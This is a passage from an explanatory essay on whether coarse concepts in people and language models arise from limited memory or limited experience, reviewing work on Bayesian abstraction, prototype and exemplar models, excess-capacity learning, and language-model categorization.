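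With k candidates, a learner without memory can guarantee at most a share of the language equal to 1 divided by the number of ways to choose ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ items from k − 1. That is one half for three candidates and 1/252 for eleven. Remembering any number of the most recent examples doesn't improve the guarantee, because long runs of uninformative strings can push the useful ones out. Choosing which examples to keep does improve it. With eleven candidates, three well-chosen examples raise the guaranteed share to 1/35, and nine raise it to the whole language. The shortage of memory therefore makes this learner cautious rather than coarse, since it eventually stops producing invalid strings but leaves out many valid ones.

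## Whether human concepts reflect limited memory or limited experience

Researchers can vary a neural network's size and its training data independently, but they can't cleanly vary a person's memory and experience separately. But psychologists have studied people's coarse concepts more closely than those of any other learner, and some of their evidence bears on whether limited memory or limited experience matters.

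### Getting a lot from a little

*How to Grow a Mind* (Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) makes the case for limited experience. People build rich causal models and generalize widely, although their sensory data are sparse, noisy and ambiguous. The paper argues that they can do this because they bring abstract knowledge to each new problem. It models this as Bayesian inference at several levels, with the higher levels supplying the priors for the lower ones.

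Suppose the forager has picked three specimens from each of ten species, and within each species all three were poisonous or all three were safe. One hypothesis is that members of a species are always alike. Another is that each species has its own proportion of poisonous members, with every proportion from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first gives each species' results a probability of 1/2 and the second gives them 1/4. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the odds after ten species favour the first by 1,024 to 1. If the forager then finds one poisonous specimen of an eleventh species, the chance that the next one from that species is poisonous is over 99.9%. Without the other ten species to go on, and with every proportion equally likely, it would be 67%.

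The forager learns little about the proportion in any one species from three specimens, but all thirty are evidence about the general hypothesis, so the forager can be sure of it first. Tenenbaum and his coauthor Noah Goodman have called this the blessing of abstraction.

"Abstract" here means general, and general knowledge need not be coarse. In this example it does support a coarse concept, because it implies that the forager should treat all members of a species alike. If the specimens had differed within species, the same calculation would have implied that the forager should keep examining each mushroom. The forager gets an inductive bias from the first ten species, and the calculation works just as well for a learner that never forgets a record. So Tenenbaum and colleagues explain well why a person with little experience needs strong prior knowledge, but scarce experience alone doesn't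 make that knowledge coarse.

### Averages and stored examples

Psychologists have long disagreed about what people keep when they learn a category. In prototype models, a person keeps one average member per category, discards the examples and assigns a new case to the category with the nearest average. In exemplar models, a person keeps every example and judges a new case by its similarity to all of them, as the forager did with a new mushroom.

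A prototype takes little memory, but it can represent only simple categories. If half of poisonous mushrooms have 2-centimetre caps, the other half have 10-centimetre caps, and safe ones have 6-centimetre caps, the average cap is 6 centimetres in both categories, so the two prototypes can't distinguish them. A learner that stored individual examples could.

The best-known evidence for prototypes comes from Michael Posner and Steven Keele, who in 1968 taught people to sort patterns of dots. The patterns in each category were distortions of one original that the learners did not see during training. Afterwards, people sorted the original more accurately than any other new pattern, as if they had worked out the average and stored it.

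A learner that stores only examples behaves the same way. Suppose four stored examples each differ from the average on two features, with no feature shared between the pairs, and every difference halves the similarity between two items. The average then has a total similarity of 4 × 1/4 = 1 to the stored examples. A stored example scores 1 for itself and 1/16 for each of the other three, about 1.19 in total. A new item that differs from the average on two other features scores 4 × 1/16 = 0.25. The learner therefore finds the average nearly as familiar as a stored example and four times as familiar as the new item, without computing an average.

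Posner and Keele later found that after a week, people had forgotten the studied patterns more than the original. A stored average could explain this, but so could blurred memories of the examples. If blurring means that each difference leaves 70% of the similarity instead of 50%, the average scores 1.96 and an old example 1.72. So how people sort new cases can't settle whether they discard the examples.

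Briscoe and Feldman (2011), in *Conceptual complexity and the bias/variance tradeoff*, treat prototype and exemplar models as the ends of one scale. Prototype models have high bias because they assume that all categories have the same simple form. Exemplar models have high variance because they can fit almost any set of examples, including accidents of the sample. Briscoe and Feldman taught people categories that ranged from a single cluster around a prototype to several separate clusters. People behaved like neither kind of model, and a model that adjusted the complexity of its hypotheses to suit the examples fitted their answers better than typical prototype and exemplar models did.

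Under the bias-variance tradeoff, a learner with few examples does best with an intermediate grain. But a learner who can store only a few averages would also end up between the two extremes. Varying the complexity of the categories can't distinguish these learners, but varying the number of examples could. People should keep adding clusters as they see more examples if limited data is the constraint, and should stop adding them if fixed memory is.

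Fass and Feldman found in *Categorization Under Complexity* that minimum description length gave a good account of how well people learned a wide range of two-dimensional categories, from regular to highly irregular. This result doesn't show whether limited memory or limited experience is responsible, because a short rule is both easier to remember and the better bet when examples are few.

Studying experts comes closer to separating the two explanations, because experts have seen far more cases than other people but have the same kind of brain. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested people who knew either dogs or birds very well. Most people identify a picture faster as a bird than as a robin. The experts were about as fast with the narrower category in their own field, but not in the other. More experience therefore went with finer concepts, as the finite-data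 explanation predicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because experts also care more about the distinctions and practise naming them. It does count against the idea that a fixed memory limit had already determined how fine people's ordinary categories are.

### Room to spare

Dubova and Sloman (2026), in *Excess Capacity Learning*, question whether people are short of memory. They define capacity as the resources a learner devotes to encoding its experiences, relative to what perfect recall of them would take. Capacity is constrained when those resources are too few, sufficient when they are just enough, and excess when they are more than enough. They argue that most cognitive scientists have assumed constrained capacity and concluded that people must compress to generalize.

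In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Dubova and Sloman (2023) illustrate the alternative with 20 noisy points from the curve y = x − 0.5x³. A straight line misses the bend. Polynomials of degree 20 and degree 1,000 both pass through every point, but the first swings wildly between the points while the second stays close to the true curve. They concede that a polynomial of degree three would do best, but a learner rarely knows the form of the true function in advance.

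Their predictions for the three kinds of learner are as follows.

| | Constrained | Sufficient | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls every past case | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predictions change with the particular sample | Little | Often a lot | Often little |
| What it learns | Simpler than its experience | As detailed as its experience | More elaborate than it needs, with redundant cues |

People show both halves of the pattern in the last column. They respond faster and more accurately to items they have met before, and they also extract averages and general patterns. Dubova and Sloman also cite evidence of redundancy. People learning artificial categories often settle on rules more complicated than necessary. When people judge the price of gems, they often can't ignore the colour, even after being told it is irrelevant.

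The use of redundant cues is weaker evidence of spare memory capacity than it seems, because scarce data also give a learner reason to keep details, as in the coffee example. That reason is enough to explain why someone keeps using the colour of a gem.

The theory implies that if a person's resources are fixed, more experience could make their predictions worse for a while, as extra examples did in regression near the interpolation threshold. Neither the limited-data nor the limited-memory explanation, in its simple form, predicts this. Finding such a dip in human learning would be good evidence for excess capacity. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against it, because a well-chosen penalty on large weights removes the same dip in regression.

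Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024), in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, tested whether a single network could both learn rules and remember individual examples, as people do. Their networks learned to match ten inputs to outputs that mixed a general rule with random noise, then learned new outputs for the same inputs. The hidden layers had 0.5, 1, 10 or 100 times the number of units needed to memorize the data. The networks with 10 or 100 times as many units learned both the rule and the individual pairs better, and forgot less of each while learning the new outputs. This shows that memorizing and generalizing need not compete within one system. The study can't show that people work this way, because it used only ten examples and an artificial task.

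### Objections to excess capacity

Some of the strongest contrary evidence comes from random patterns, which image networks memorize easily. In *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues confirmed that people learn even a few such patterns extremely poorly, and attributed the difference to the networks' surplus capacity.

Dubova and Sloman's 2023 paper separates how much information people can take in at once from the resources they use to represent it. They could reply that attention and working memory limit how much people take in, while the resources for representing it could still be ample. But this reply makes the theory hard to test, because whenever someone fails to recall an example, a defender can say that the person never took it in.

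The theory also needs a clearer distinction between sufficient and excess capacity. The Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning, inspired by an AI phenomenon* (2026) explains the difference with a diner who eats a bad burger and remembers both the restaurant and the day of the week. The day seems irrelevant but may reveal which chef was working. Yet the day is part of the experience, so a learner with sufficient capacity would remember it too. The example is a good argument for keeping details until their use becomes clear, but it doesn't require a representation richer than the experience, which is how the 2023 paper defines excess capacity.

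Shtulman (2026), in his commentary *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two*, accepts that people may keep the details of their experiences but doubts that they always combine them. Most people have watched the sun cross the sky and have also learned that the earth orbits the sun. When they judge statements under time pressure, they are slower and less accurate on "the earth orbits the sun" than on "the moon orbits the earth", which is consistent with both ideas. He concludes that people hold two competing representations. If so, the details stored with the older one don't make the newer one more reliable, and storing more detail need not produce finer concepts.

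Dubova and Sloman themselves list findings that fit limited capacity better than limited experience. People routinely forget, the senses compress what they receive, and people plan with coarse descriptions of their situation and their options. Dubova and Sloman suggest that the brain may compress at some stages and expand at others.

It is hard to tell from a rough count of synapses which regime the whole brain is in. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses and an 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so there are some 40,000 synapses for each second of life. That is ample to store the gist of each second, but not a full record of what the eyes received, which runs to millions of bits. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, speculates that brains are extremely overparameterized learners trained on small, varied data, and that this is why people generalize so well from so little. Gwern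 also expects such a learner to memorize little of its data, whereas Dubova and Sloman define excess capacity by perfect recall.

A learner may store items coarsely even when it has plenty of room. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Working Memory Limits Tied to Learning, Not Just Capacity* describes simulations of working memory in which one model learned to group similar colours, such as blue and light blue, while another had ample space but could not group them. The second model was worse at storing and retrieving items because it never learned to use its space. If people resemble the first model, they may merge colours because merging makes memory easier to manage, not because they lack storage or examples.

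### Language models on the same scale

Dubova and Sloman tentatively class production language models as constrained. Attempts to extract training text suggest that language models memorize between 0.2% and 1.5% of it, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can raise that to as much as 16%. These figures are lower bounds, since a model may have memorized text that nobody has managed to extract. The classification is still plausible, because production models train on far more text than they could store.

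Language models also seem to discard detail as they train. Prolific's *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* describes work by Henry Conklin and colleagues on OLMo2, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. Early in training, the model's internal representations became more complex as it learned its task. Later they became less complex but stayed about as useful for the task.

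Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the categories of language models and people directly. The human data came from classic psychological studies in which people judged how well items such as "robin" fit categories such as "bird". They grouped the same words by the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words, and scored each grouping by

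complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about the item's identity. With 1,024 items in 32 equal categories, complexity is log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category, and β sets how much distortion matters. A lower score means a better trade-off between complexity and distortion.

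The models' broad categories matched the human ones well above chance, but the models were much worse at capturing which members people consider typical. The models' groupings were more efficient than the human categories by the combined score. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep nuance that counts as inefficiency under this score.

The difference in typicality is more convincing than the difference in efficiency, which arises partly because a standard clustering method chooses groups by minimizing the same squared distances that the score penalizes. The score also doesn't measure some uses of human categories. For example, "pet" groups goldfish with dogs because people treat them alike, however far apart their embeddings are.

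### What far more experience would do

If people's concepts are coarse mainly because their experience is limited, a system with much more experience of the same world should draw finer distinctions, even if it learns by the same principles. One newer model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 190,000 years of continuous speech at the speaking pace Griffiths used for GPT-3. A person who listens or reads for eight hours a day over 60 years takes in the equivalent of 20 years, so the model's data is close to 10,000 times larger.

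Under the cube-root rule for bins, a system with 10,000 times as many examples as a person can support about 22 times as many categories. If the person divides a quantity into 10 levels, such a system would divide it into about 215, and most of its distinctions would have no human name.

That factor depends on the problem being very simple, with one measured feature, evenly spread examples and a target that changes at a constant rate. With 20 features and an equally smooth target, the corresponding formula gives about 4,300 times as many cells but divides each feature only about 1.5 times as finely. If the world has a fixed number of kinds, the learner's categories stop getting finer once it has found those kinds, as happened with Still and Bialek's five clusters.

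The 10,000 is also a count of tokens, not of examples that bear on one question. Much of the extra text repeats other text or concerns other subjects. A person with eyes and hands may have more relevant data on what a robin looks like or how a peach feels than a model trained on text. This could be one reason the models in the study by Shani and colleagues did badly on typicality, although they were trained on far more text than any of the people had read.

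Memory can also limit how fine a learner's distinctions are, as it did for the learner with room for only ten averages. If Dubova and Sloman are right about language models, those models are closer to that learner's position than people are.

People also draw on experience other than their own. Someone who learns the word "poisonous" from other people gets a distinction based on many lifetimes of foraging, so how finely an inherited concept divides things reflects much more data than one person could gather. Language models learn from text written by people who use these concepts, and learning the writers' categories helps them predict that text. They can therefore adopt human distinctions even where their own data would support finer ones.
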